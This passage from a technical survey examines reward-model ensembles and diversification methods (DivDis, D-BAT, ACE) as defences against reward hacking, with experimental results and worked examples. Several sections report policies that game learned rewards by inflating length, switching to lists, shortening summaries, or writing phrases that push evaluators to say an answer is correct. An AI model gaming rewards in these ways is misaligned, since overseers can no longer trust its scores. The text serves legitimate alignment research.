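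Resampling can make members disagree about a pattern that rests on a few examples, but it does little about a bias in the labels that runs through the whole dataset. Suppose people had chosen the longer summary in 53 percent of the 92,858 comparisons in the full training set. Across random halves of the set, that share would have a standard deviation of only about 0.16 percentage points, so practically every member would learn from data in which people chose the longer summary more often than the shorter one.

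Training each member on entirely separate comparisons has a similar limit. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained a policy on one reward model and scored it with another trained on different comparisons. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. But both models were pretrained on the same data, so the gap between their scores may have understated the real error.

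### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

To test whether sharing a pretrained model limits diversity, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a type of language model developed at Google, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the model's starting values and determined which part of the corpus it saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

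The first task was to judge summaries of Reddit posts, and the second was to judge replies from an assistant. For both, the reward models learned from human comparisons. The third was to judge whether a summary of a news article was factually consistent with the article, which the models learned from individually labelled examples.

The models performed almost equally well on held-out data in all three tasks. At every size, the standard deviation of accuracy among the 25 was at most 1.2 percentage points.

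The differences were larger when the researchers used the models to choose responses. In *best-of-K selection*, a system draws K candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows the average score given to the summary chosen from 64 Reddit candidates by the model that chose it, by models from the same pretraining run, and by models from other pretraining runs.

| Size of the reward models | The selecting model | Same pretraining, different fine-tuning | Different pretraining |
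|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At the largest size, the selecting model scored its choice 0.53 points higher than models from other pretraining runs did. Other models from its own pretraining run scored the choice 0.28 points higher, so they repeated about half of the excess. At the two smaller sizes, they repeated more than 70 percent of it. A new fine-tuning seed exposes some errors because it can change how a model weighs the features it acquired in pretraining. A new pretraining seed can also change which features are easy for the model to use, and it exposes more errors. But an error that all 25 models make doesn't show up in these differences, since it raises all the scores being compared equally.

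The researchers then built ensembles of five members and used the mean score to select the best of 64 summaries. A larger T5 reward model compared each selected summary with one from the original policy. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the selected summary won 90 percent of the time when the members differed in pretraining, 87.3 percent when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3 percent when a single reward model was used. For the best of 32 assistant replies, the figures were 81.6, 80.5 and 77.9 percent.

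The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the members, so it may have shared some of their errors. The researchers therefore repeated the test with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on them. Both kinds of ensemble still beat single reward models. The advantage of varying pretraining over varying fine-tuning was significant for summaries but not for assistant replies.

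Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the reward model than best-of-K selection does, because it changes the policy itself and can move it much further. Developers usually limit this movement by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the policy's distribution of responses has changed. When the researchers trained the assistant with the smallest reward models, halving the weight of this penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the larger judge's average score from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with different fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with different pretraining seeds.

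Different pretraining therefore reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. At the 3-billion size, its advantage over different fine-tuning could almost disappear. For summaries, with the weakest deduction, the judge's average score was 2.37 with different pretraining and 2.36 with different fine-tuning, against 1.73 for a single model. Coste and colleagues were more optimistic about ensembles, but they used synthetic labels rather than human ones.

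### Exploits that survive a change of seed

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined what the policies wrote after reinforcement learning. They found five changes in the text that ensembles with different pretraining seeds did not prevent, because the members rewarded those changes.

The assistant began to answer in lists more often. In the original comparisons, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists. After training, the share was about 50 percent for the policy trained on the ensemble and for the policies trained individually on three of its five members.

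The summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long. They also contained more copied text, and the longest string of characters they shared with the post doubled in length. In the comparisons, people had only slightly preferred longer summaries and copying.

Policies trained for factual consistency changed in the opposite direction. Their summaries of news articles became shorter, and fewer of them contained numbers. This happened with every member and with the ensemble.

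Optimization can turn a slight preference for length into a large change. Suppose a reward model adds $a\ell$ to a summary's score, where $\ell$ is the summary's length in standard deviations from the average. If $a = 0.1$, then under the Bradley–Terry model people would choose a summary that is one standard deviation longer 52.5 percent of the time, other things being equal, which is hard to notice in a dataset.

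Now let $\tau$ be the weight of the KL deduction. The policy that gets the highest score after the deduction is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. If lengths follow a normal distribution under $\pi_0$ and are independent of everything else that affects the score, the average length rises by $a/\tau$ standard deviations. With $\tau = 0.5$, this is 0.2 standard deviations. With $\tau = 0.03$, it is 3.3, so the typical summary is longer than almost anything the starting policy would write. Eisenstein and colleagues used both of these weights in their summarization runs. Good qualities also increase in this model, but in practice a policy soon runs out of ways to write a better summary, while it can easily write a longer one.

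Changing the seed helps little if it changes only the size of $a$. Suppose five members have the values 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and are otherwise identical. For a long summary, the mean score then includes $0.1\ell$, and the standard deviation among the members is about $0.014\ell$. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves $0.086\ell$. At $\tau = 0.03$, the average length still rises by 2.9 standard deviations, compared with 3.3 without the penalty, because the reward grows faster with length than the penalty does. To remove the incentive, the members would have to differ in whether they reward length at all.

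This model does not explain the lists, since people in the original comparisons showed no clear preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can extrapolate in the same way. Ensembles often estimate uncertainty usefully near the boundary between good and bad examples, but underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. A policy can move into a region with no data to correct the members, where they all continue the same mistaken pattern. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately.

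Average disagreement is a poor guide to whether members share a blind spot. During reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, the reward models agreed less and less about how to rank the policy's outputs, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. Yet the summaries became longer whichever member was used for training. Members can score many details of a response differently and still all favor longer responses.

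The shorter news summaries may have another cause. A shorter summary contains fewer claims that could contradict the article, so it may really be more consistent with it. The reward didn't measure whether the summary was informative. No choice of seed could correct this, because every member learned to score only consistency. This would fit the finding that ensembles brought only small gains on this task, with little difference between the two kinds.

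### Reward models from different developers

These experiments date from 2023, and their reward models were small by today's standards. Developers can now download strong reward models from several organizations, so an ensemble of models with different architectures may cost less to build than one that requires new pretraining runs. These models can differ in design, pretraining corpus, fine-tuning data and training method, but organizations often train on similar text and the same public comparison datasets.

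*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested five public reward models for several biases. Skywork trained three of them with nearly the same method but on different base models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 8 billion, and Qwen3 with 0.6 billion. The Allen Institute for AI built the fourth, also on Llama 3.1. The fifth was an older model from the OpenAssistant project, based on DeBERTa, which has a different architecture. All but the fifth ranked near the top of a standard benchmark.

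All five models penalized expressions of uncertainty. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began by admitting doubt. Adding such an admission to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over wrong answers by 22.6 percent on average. An ensemble of these models could therefore teach a policy to sound certain when it is wrong, with little disagreement among them to warn the developer.

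All five also favoured agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model judged correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. The rates for the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models were close, at 24 and 31 percent, although one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. The Allen Institute's model was built on the same Llama model as one of Skywork's, but its rate was 58 percent. For this bias, fine-tuning seems to have mattered more than the base model, but three models are too few to be sure.

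These rates do not measure how often all five models make the same mistake on the same question. All five would agree with a wrong user about 1 percent of the time if their mistakes were independent, and about 24 percent of the time, the rate of the best model, if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible. These figures are approximate because the researchers tested each model only on questions it could answer. A developer would need the results for individual questions to know how much protection an ensemble offers.

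Models from different developers do disagree usefully about length. Fein and colleagues tested whether models preferred correct answers to wrong ones on school mathematics problems, using a normal and a wordy version of each correct answer. The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy, while several of the newer models chose it less often. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the old preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Members of an ensemble that combined old and new models would disagree about wordy answers, but members of an ensemble with only newer models could share the new bias.

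The researchers also found that all five reward models gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text that was typical of particular language models. The correlations between score and typicality averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Text from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families is common in public preference data, which may be why reward models from different organizations score styles similarly.

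Correcting a known shared bias in each member may be easier than looking for a member without it. To correct the length bias, Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activations on wordy and concise versions of correct answers. They took the average difference as a direction and removed each activation's component along it. When the models selected the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

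Similar corrections reduced the bias against uncertainty, but they could not reduce support for users' wrong suggestions without also reducing support for right ones or causing other problems. The method also requires examples of the bias, so it can't replace diversity as a defence against biases that nobody has found.

### Mixed ensembles under optimization

Tests of fixed answers can show that models from different developers share a bias, but they don't measure how well a mixed ensemble holds up against a search for high-scoring answers. Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models from three families with best-of-K selection. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and they tried every combination of the five reward models. The full ensemble selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single reward model (95 percent interval 0.3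 to 5.8), and it overstated the quality of its selections less. The benefit was modest, and the test was narrow because only 3 percent of the generated answers were correct.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, put a mixed ensemble under much stronger pressure. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. Evaluator models read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability they gave to "Yes". When the model evaluated its own solutions, its accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeatedly stated the final answer.

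The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the Qwen3 model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. This average is fairly conservative because the rewards are log probabilities, so one very low probability pulls it down sharply. If three evaluators gave "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gave it 0.01, the reward would be the same as if all four had given it 0.29. The reward rose more smoothly with the ensemble, but the same late collapse followed. The policy had found patterns of reasoning that led most of the evaluators to give "Yes" a high probability even when the answer was wrong.

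This is direct evidence that using evaluators from different providers does not guarantee protection against reward hacking. But it is a limited test of reward-model ensembles. The evaluators were general language models prompted with a question rather than fine-tuned on human comparisons, and one of them changed along with the policy. The reward also had no separate penalty for disagreement. A tendency to output "Yes" for a confident solution may be especially common among models used this way.

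A small amount of outside information worked better than the extra evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts used a single evaluator and included the true answer in its prompt for 1 percent of the problems. This largely prevented the collapse, and accuracy declined only slightly. When they included true answers for 10 percent of the problems, accuracy remained stable.

None of these experiments isolates the benefit of changing the provider. That would require comparing ensembles of the same size, tested on the same candidates, whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed, only in pretraining seed, or in architecture and provider. Afrin and Shihab call for such a comparison and say they can't tell from their results whether judges from different families work better together than judges from the same family. They recommend measuring how the members' errors vary together on the policy's own responses,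 because two models with different names can make the same mistakes.

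## Training members to disagree

Different seeds, samples or developers can make the members of an ensemble differ, but ordinary training doesn't reward them for it. Each member only has to fit the labels, so if one easily learned feature is enough, they can all end up using it. *Diversification* still requires the members to fit the labelled data, but adds a penalty to the training objective when they are too similar outside it.

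### Why separately trained networks use the same feature

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of ordinary training to find functions that depend on simple features. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's complexity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. Their networks used the handwritten digit and ignored the vehicle, although they were able to learn the vehicle. One of the same architectures classified the vehicles with 95.4 percent accuracy when the digits were absent.

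In one test on artificial data, the networks used the simple feature, which could predict only 95 percent of the labels, even though each complex feature could predict all of them. Their accuracy stayed at about 95 percent.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this for a small network with one hidden layer. Gradient descent gives large weights to the simple feature and barely changes the weights on the complex one, probably because once the simple feature accounts for the labels, little error remains to push the network towards other features.

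A new seed doesn't remove the bias, because the bias comes from the training procedure. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues built images from four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. Each block alone predicted the label. They trained 32 networks with different seeds and tested each on images in which only one block still matched the label. The best network scored 99.7 percent on the digits. For each of the other three blocks, the best score was between 50.0 and 51.2 percent, about chance.

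### One network with several heads

Lee and colleagues proposed the method DivDis ("Diversify and Disambiguate") in 2022. In their running example, the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. The method also needs unlabelled photographs in which the animals and backgrounds appear in other combinations, such as a cow in the desert.

DivDis trains one network with several final layers, or *heads*, and each head is a member of the ensemble. Every training step uses a batch of labelled photographs and a batch of unlabelled ones. The network minimizes

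$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_i \,\|\, p\big).$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}$ is the usual classification loss of head $i$ on the labelled photographs. The term $I$ is the *mutual information* between the outputs of two heads on the unlabelled ones:

$$I(f_i, f_j) = \sum_{a,b} p_{ij}(a,b)\, \log \frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}.$$

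Here $p_i(a)$ is the share of unlabelled photographs to which head $i$ gives label $a$, and $p_{ij}(a,b)$ is the share on which head $i$ outputs $a$ and head $j$ outputs $b$. In practice the heads output probabilities, and DivDis averages those. Mutual information is zero when one head's output doesn't help predict the other's.

A head could reach zero by labelling every unlabelled photograph "cow", since a constant output carries no information. The last term prevents this by comparing the share of each label in the head's outputs with an expected share $p$, which the developer can copy from the labelled data.

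DivDis also changes the shared part of the network, unlike the experiment that trained ten final layers on a frozen network, so training can add features that would otherwise be missing. On a simple two-dimensional problem, the heads first learned almost the same function and diverged only after they fitted the labels.

The developer then has to choose a head. DivDis ranks the unlabelled inputs by the total distance between the heads' outputs, and a person labels the top few, usually 16. DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of these right. The developer can also choose by inspecting which part of an image each head uses, which may require no new labels.

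### Why the heads should not be exact opposites

Rewarding two heads for giving different labels to every unlabelled photograph is the simplest way to make them differ, but a head that outputs "camel" wherever the other outputs "cow" may have learned nothing new. Lee and colleagues point out that a classifier and its exact opposite use the same feature. Mutual information is as high for an exact opposite as for a copy, because both predict the other head's output equally well.

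Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do reward opposition, in a method called D-BAT. They train the first network normally and freeze it. They then train a second network to fit the labelled data while minimizing its agreement with the first on unlabelled inputs. For two classes, 0 and 1, the agreement loss on an input $x$ is

$$A(x) = -\log\big(\,p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\,\big),$$

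where $p_1(0)$ is the probability that the first network gives to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the networks would output different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. The developer multiplies the loss by a weight $\alpha$. Training both networks at once proved unstable, which is why D-BAT trains them in sequence.

Their argument for opposition starts from the worst case. Suppose the true rule $h^*$ is one of the hypotheses $\mathcal{H}^*$ that fit the labelled data. The first network's error rate on the unlabelled inputs can't then be higher than its rate of disagreement with the most different hypothesis in that set:

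$$\Pr[h_1(x) \ne h^*(x)] \;\le\; \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}^*} \Pr[h_1(x) \ne h(x)].$$

D-BAT trains the second network to approach this maximum. If training succeeds, the disagreement between the two networks shows how wrong the first one could be. If training stops at a hypothesis too similar to the first network's, the disagreement underestimates this possible error. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that two loss functions from later work on the same idea are not *Bayes consistent*, so minimizing them need not maximize the actual disagreement, even with unlimited data.

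### Cows and camels under both losses

Suppose the first head has learned the background, so it outputs "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. The table shows each loss for four possible second heads on two pools of unlabelled photographs. In the first pool, all four combinations of animal and background are equally common. The second contains only cows on sand and camels on grass, in equal numbers. Mutual information is in bits and treats the outputs as certain. For the agreement loss, each head gives its label a probability of 0.99, because the loss would be infinite if two heads agreed with certainty.

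| The second head | Mutual information, all four combinations | Agreement loss, all four combinations | Mutual information, conflicts only | Agreement loss, conflicts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copies the background head | 1 | 3.92 | 1 | 3.92 |
| recognizes the animal | 0 | 1.97 | 1 | 0.02 |
| outputs "cow" only for a cow on grass | 0.31 | 2.95 | 0 | 1.97 |
| reverses the background head | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

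With all four combinations, mutual information is lowest for the head that recognizes the animal, which is the result DivDis is designed to produce. The agreement loss is lowest for the reversed head. That head gets every labelled photograph wrong, so a small enough $\alpha$ rules it out, and the animal head has the lowest loss of the rest. With a large $\alpha$, D-BAT may produce a head that disagrees more but makes errors on the labelled data. Pagliardini and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ from 1 down to one millionth, with smaller values for larger networks and for unlabelled images that resembled the labelled ones.

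When the animal and background conflict in every photograph in the pool, the animal head and the background head give opposite labels on all of them. D-BAT then finds the animal head easily, but DivDis penalizes it as heavily as a copy of the background head. The head that outputs "cow" only for a cow on grass would label the whole pool "camel", so it would avoid this penalty but incur the one on constant outputs. DivDis would most favor a head that follows the animal on half of these photographs and the background on the other half.

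Pagliardini and colleagues use a case of this second kind to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity, while Lee and colleagues use the reversed head to argue against plain disagreement. Each objection holds for a different pool of unlabelled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove this for linear classifiers on a two-dimensional problem in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. D-BAT recovers the true rule when the pool contains only conflicts, and a sequential version of DivDis recovers it when the pool is balanced. They also find that architecture matters and that training more than two hypotheses hardly helps.

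### Making the gradients differ

Teney and colleagues need no unlabelled data. They compare how two classifiers respond to small changes in an input. The gradient $\nabla g(h)$ lists how strongly each part of the input representation $h$ affects the classifier's highest score. For each pair of classifiers and each training example, they add the penalty

$$\delta_{12}(h) = \nabla g_1(h) \cdot \nabla g_2(h),$$

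which is large when both classifiers respond to the same parts. In the cow and camel case, suppose a classifier's score is $w_a a + w_b b$, where $a$ measures the animal and $b$ the background. Its gradient is $(w_a, w_b)$. Two classifiers that use only the background, with gradients $(0,1)$ and $(0,1)$, have a penalty of 1. If one of them switches to the animal, its gradient becomes $(1,0)$ and the penalty falls to 0.

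All the classifiers must fit the labels, so they give nearly the same output at the training examples. Because their gradients differ, their outputs diverge as the input moves away from those examples.

Together, the 32 classifiers trained with this penalty on the four-block images used all four blocks. The best ones scored 81.8 percent on the house numbers, 69.2 percent on the clothing and 61.1 percent on the vehicles. Networks trained with only one informative block reached 89.7, 77.4 and 68.7 percent, so the penalty recovered much of what ordinary training had missed.

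But classifiers with different gradients can still use the same features. Pagliardini and colleagues tried the gradient penalty with two classifiers and found that it either captured the second feature poorly or reduced accuracy. They suggest that a network's gradients can be orthogonal in many ways while encoding the same information. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the four-block images, 16 classifiers with the gradient penalty fell to chance on everything except the digits. Four DivDis heads reached 73.0 percent on the house numbers and 69.2 percent on the clothing, but only 52.7 percent on the vehicles. On the original small images, 96 classifiers with the gradient penalty did better than four DivDis heads.

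### Results on image benchmarks

The clearest successes came from datasets in which the spurious feature predicts the label perfectly. Waterbirds consists of cut-out pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Lee and colleagues removed every training image in which the bird and the background didn't match, and used the original validation images, which include all four combinations of bird and background, as unlabelled data. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination a classifier handles worst.

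DivDis with two heads reached 82.4 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for a plain ensemble of two networks and 33.4 percent for the paper's version of the gradient method. Using new labels to choose the better member of the plain ensemble, as DivDis does with its heads, reached only 36.0 percent because neither network had learned the bird well enough. Without the term that discourages constant outputs, DivDis dropped to 77.5 percent.

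DivDis recognized the vehicle with more than 75 percent accuracy on the images that join a digit to a vehicle. Ordinary training and two methods designed to resist spurious features stayed at about 50 percent. Those two methods give more weight to hard or rare training examples, but no example in this dataset shows a digit with the wrong vehicle.

D-BAT reached 73.3 percent accuracy on a similar dataset when its unlabelled images came from the test distribution, compared with 50.0 percent for ordinary training. When the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks, it reached only 58.0 percent. The gains were smaller on more natural data. On the standard version of Waterbirds, in which 5 percent of the training images break the pattern, D-BAT raised average accuracy from 86.0 to 88.7 percent.

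Chest X-rays are a closer parallel to the surgical ink on skin lesions. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in the chest, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the condition. Patients without a drain most need the diagnosis. Lee and colleagues measured how well classifiers ranked these patients' X-rays, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DivDis raised the score slightly, from 0.717 to 0.737.

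DivDis had its weakest result on the standard version of CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious feature. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0 percent, compared with 81.1 percent for JTT, a method that retrains with more weight on the examples a first model got wrong. But JTT needed labels for the spurious feature to choose its settings. Without them, its accuracy fell to 40.6 percent, while DivDis stayed at 55.0.

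Standard CelebA contains some training portraits that break the correlation, and JTT can learn from them. DivDis makes no special use of them. Lee and colleagues then tested four versions of CelebA that used other pairs of attributes and had these portraits removed. DivDis had the best worst-group accuracy on three of them, including 85.6 percent on a version where the next best method reached 59.3. On the fourth, it reached 67.1 percent, below ordinary training at 71.9. Diversification is therefore most useful when the labelled data can't separate the hypotheses. If even a few examples can separate them, methods that use those examples may work better.

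### Later methods

These three methods date from 2021 and 2022 and were tested on networks or datasets that are small by current standards. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) tried the losses of DivDis and D-BAT on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million labelled training images in a thousand classes. The losses did little to make the members disagree. On slightly corrupted images, five members trained this way gave an average of 1.04 different labels per image, compared with 1.09 for an ordinary ensemble.

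Their own method needs no separate unlabelled data. It encourages members to disagree on the hardest training images by adding the D-BAT loss for a random pair of members at each step, weighted by the ensemble's error on each image. This produced far more disagreement, and possibly too much. In the version that was best at detecting corrupted images, the five members gave five different labels even to ordinary images, so counting the different labels no longer distinguished ordinary images from slightly corrupted ones. A finer score based on the members' probabilities still rose from 3.98 on ordinary images to 4.16 on slightly corrupted ones.

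*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem in the cow and camel table, where each loss suits only one kind of pool. In its method, ACE, the developer sets a minimum share of unlabelled inputs on which the hypotheses should differ. With two heads and a minimum of 10 percent, ACE finds the 5 percent of inputs most likely to be "cow" for the first head and "camel" for the second, and the 5 percent most likely to be the reverse. It trains the heads to give those labels confidently and applies no disagreement loss to the other inputs, so the heads can agree on a cow on grass without a penalty.

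Across six datasets, ACE with a minimum of 10 percent did best when the features conflicted in 10 percent of the unlabelled data. With a minimum of 50 percent, it did best when they conflicted in 50 percent or more, but poorly when they conflicted less often. The developer still has to make a reasonable guess at the minimum, although Daniels and colleagues propose ways to choose it without target labels.

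*DIVERSE* adds adjustable layers to a trained network and, without retraining it, searches for settings that keep its accuracy but change its individual predictions. Its tests cover only small image datasets. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) adds a diversity term for tasks on which annotators disagree because several readings may be valid. The ensemble's members are supposed to represent different legitimate answers, so the method does not look for one correct hypothesis among several wrong ones.

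### Little work on reward models

By late 2026, little published work had trained reward models to disagree on unlabelled responses. The closest test is an early one by Daniels and colleagues on *measurement tampering detection*, where a language model has to tell whether an outcome happened or whether someone interfered with its measurements. ACE was competitive with existing methods without using the untrusted measurements. This task is close to distinguishing harm that occurs from harm that someone records, but it is still classification of fixed examples. *UMM-RM* lists many kinds of reward-model ensemble, including ones that average the members' parameters, mix specialized experts or emphasize diversity in the reward signals. The four evaluators that Rentschler and Roberts averaged came from different developers, but nobody had trained them to disagree.

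The losses would be easy to apply to reward models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each reward model gives a probability that the first of two responses is better, so each comparison is a two-class problem. The unlabelled data could be pairs of responses from the policy. If the order within each pair is random, the first response should be better half the time, and any reward model will give it an average probability of one half, so the term against constant outputs would be unnecessary.

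Getting useful disagreement would be harder. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails when a network can distinguish labelled from unlabelled inputs more easily than it can learn a new feature. The network can then fit the labelled data and reverse its outputs on the unlabelled inputs. A policy's responses become more recognizable as training moves it away from its starting point, which would make this shortcut easier. An objective based on mutual information would not reward a complete reversal, but it would reward arbitrary answers.

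Noisy labels make the problem worse. Suppose annotators choose the better response 72 percent of the time, and a developer accepts any reward model within one percentage point of that accuracy. Each time a model reverses a correct answer, its expected accuracy on that comparison falls from 72 to 28 percent. It could therefore reverse about 2.3 percent of its answers on the labelled distribution and still pass, compared with 1 percent if the labels were perfect. Training members to disagree could produce these reversals, creating disagreement that isn't evidence of what people want.

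### Choosing one head or keeping them all

DivDis uses disagreement to find the inputs worth labelling and then discards all heads but one. Teney and colleagues also intend the developer to choose a single model, and stress that this requires information from outside the training data. A disagreement penalty keeps every head and needs no new labels. Heads that work well for choosing a single model may not work well for a disagreement penalty.

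When a developer chooses one head, the quality of the others doesn't matter, but under a penalty for disagreement, a bad head still affects the result. Suppose the animal head and the background head both score an image +1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel". A cow in the desert gets +1 from the animal head and −1 from the background head, so both the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation are −1, the same as for a camel in the desert. A policy trained on this score would learn to produce cows on grass, which is safe but excludes half of what the user would accept. Choosing the animal head would restore the desert cow, but then no second head would lower the score if the animal head mistook another animal for a cow.

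Experiments that keep all the members mostly average their outputs or use disagreement as a warning. On images of tumours from a new hospital, the better of two D-BAT members reached 93.1 percent accuracy and their average reached 91.9 percent. Averaging did better on ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. The average of Rubinstein and colleagues' five members reached 48.7 percent there, while the best single member reached 45.3 percent. With 50 members the average rose to 53.8 percent, although accuracy on ordinary images was about two points lower than a plain ensemble's.

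Trained disagreement can work well as a warning. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four on five classes of images, then showed them images of other things. Ordinary ensembles often gave one of the five classes a probability above 0.9, while the D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) also keeps all its heads and treats unlabelled inputs on which they disagree as outliers. None of these tests let a policy search for inputs with high scores and low disagreement.

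In an ordinary ensemble, the spread of scores reflects how much training runs happen to vary, but after diversification it also depends on the weight the developer gave the disagreement loss. A penalty that suited the ordinary ensemble could therefore be far too strong, and the developer would have to retune it. Selective disagreement, as in ACE, should cause fewer false warnings than a loss that pushes members apart on every input.

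A developer could also combine the two uses, by labelling some disputed inputs, removing the heads that the labels contradict and applying a penalty to those that remain. This resembles KWIK learning, which keeps every candidate that has done well so far. With noisy judgements, one label is not enough to remove a head. Lee and colleagues show that, to choose the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1 - \delta$, a developer needs at most about

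$$m = \frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

randomly chosen labels, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next. Suppose two reward models disagree on a set of comparisons, and one of them is right every time. If people's labels are right 75 percent of the time, the models' measured error rates are 25 and 75 percent, and 36 labels from this set are enough for 95 percent confidence. If the labels are right only 60 percent of the time, it takes 220. Twenty heads instead of two, with the same $\Delta$, would raise the first figure only to 54.

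These labels come from inputs where the heads disagree, so they can't reveal a mistake that all the heads make. If every head had learned to classify any animal behind a fence as a cow, a camel behind a fence would never reach the top of the list for labelling.

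## Why more hypotheses may still miss the right one

When every head makes the same mistake, the obvious response is to train more heads. Pagliardini and colleagues say D-BAT aims for a set of hypotheses spread widely enough to cover every solution the training data allow, so that one of them must be close to the truth. *Coverage* is how well the learned heads represent the whole set of hypotheses that fit the data. With full coverage, the safety guarantee for the minimum rule would hold.

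Full coverage is possible when the set of hypotheses that fit the data is simple. Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads on a two-dimensional problem in which each head could only represent a straight line, and together the 20 lines spanned the range of lines that fit the data. But neural networks can represent far more functions than straight lines.

### Counting the labellings that fit

Suppose a learner can represent every possible labelling of the inputs. The training data fix only the labels of the training inputs, so with $q$ classes and $n$ new inputs, $q^n$ labellings fit the data equally well, as Benoit and colleagues point out. For two classes and 100 new photographs, that is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ labellings. Only about one in 65 quadrillion of them is right on at least 90 of the photographs, so a developer who drew from them at random would practically never find one that accurate.

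Choosing labellings that differ as much as possible doesn't guarantee that one of them is good, either. Benoit and colleagues prove that, with two classes, there can be $2n-1$ hypotheses such that any two agree on at most half of the $n$ new inputs and none is right on more than half. The table shows such a set for four inputs whose true label is always +.

| Hypothesis | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Number right |
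|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | − | − | − | − | 0 |
| B | + | − | + | − | 2 |
| C | − | + | − | + | 2 |
| D | + | + | − | − | 2 |
| E | − | − | + | + | 2 |
| F | + | − | − | + | 2 |
| G | − | + | + | − | 2 |

B and C are exact opposites, as are D and E, and F and G. Every other pair agrees on exactly two inputs. By the usual measures this is a very diverse ensemble, yet its best member is no more accurate than a coin toss. A majority vote is wrong on every input, because on each one four of the seven hypotheses output −.

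The seven disagree on every input, which would warn the developer, but a smaller ensemble might not give that warning. Any two of A, B, D and G also agree on only two inputs, but all four output − for input 4. If + means "dangerous" and − means "safe", these four diverse members would all approve a dangerous input.

The proof works for any true labelling. It starts from a *Hadamard code*, a set of $2n$ strings of $n$ signs in which any two strings differ in at least half of their positions. Benoit and colleagues then reverse the signs in the same positions of every string, choosing those positions so that one string becomes the true labelling. Any two strings still differ in as many positions as before, so each of the other $2n-1$ strings is wrong on at least half of the inputs. Such a code exists whenever $n$ is a power of two, so the problem doesn't disappear with a larger pool. It doesn't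 exist for every $n$, however. With three inputs, for example, only three hypotheses could meet the conditions instead of five.

This worst case shows that a diverse but useless ensemble can exist, but a real network strongly favours some labellings over others. Benoit and colleagues measured this preference with an *agreement score*. They trained two networks on the same labelling from different starting values and counted how often the two agreed on new inputs. If a labelling suits the network, both runs should generalize in the same way.

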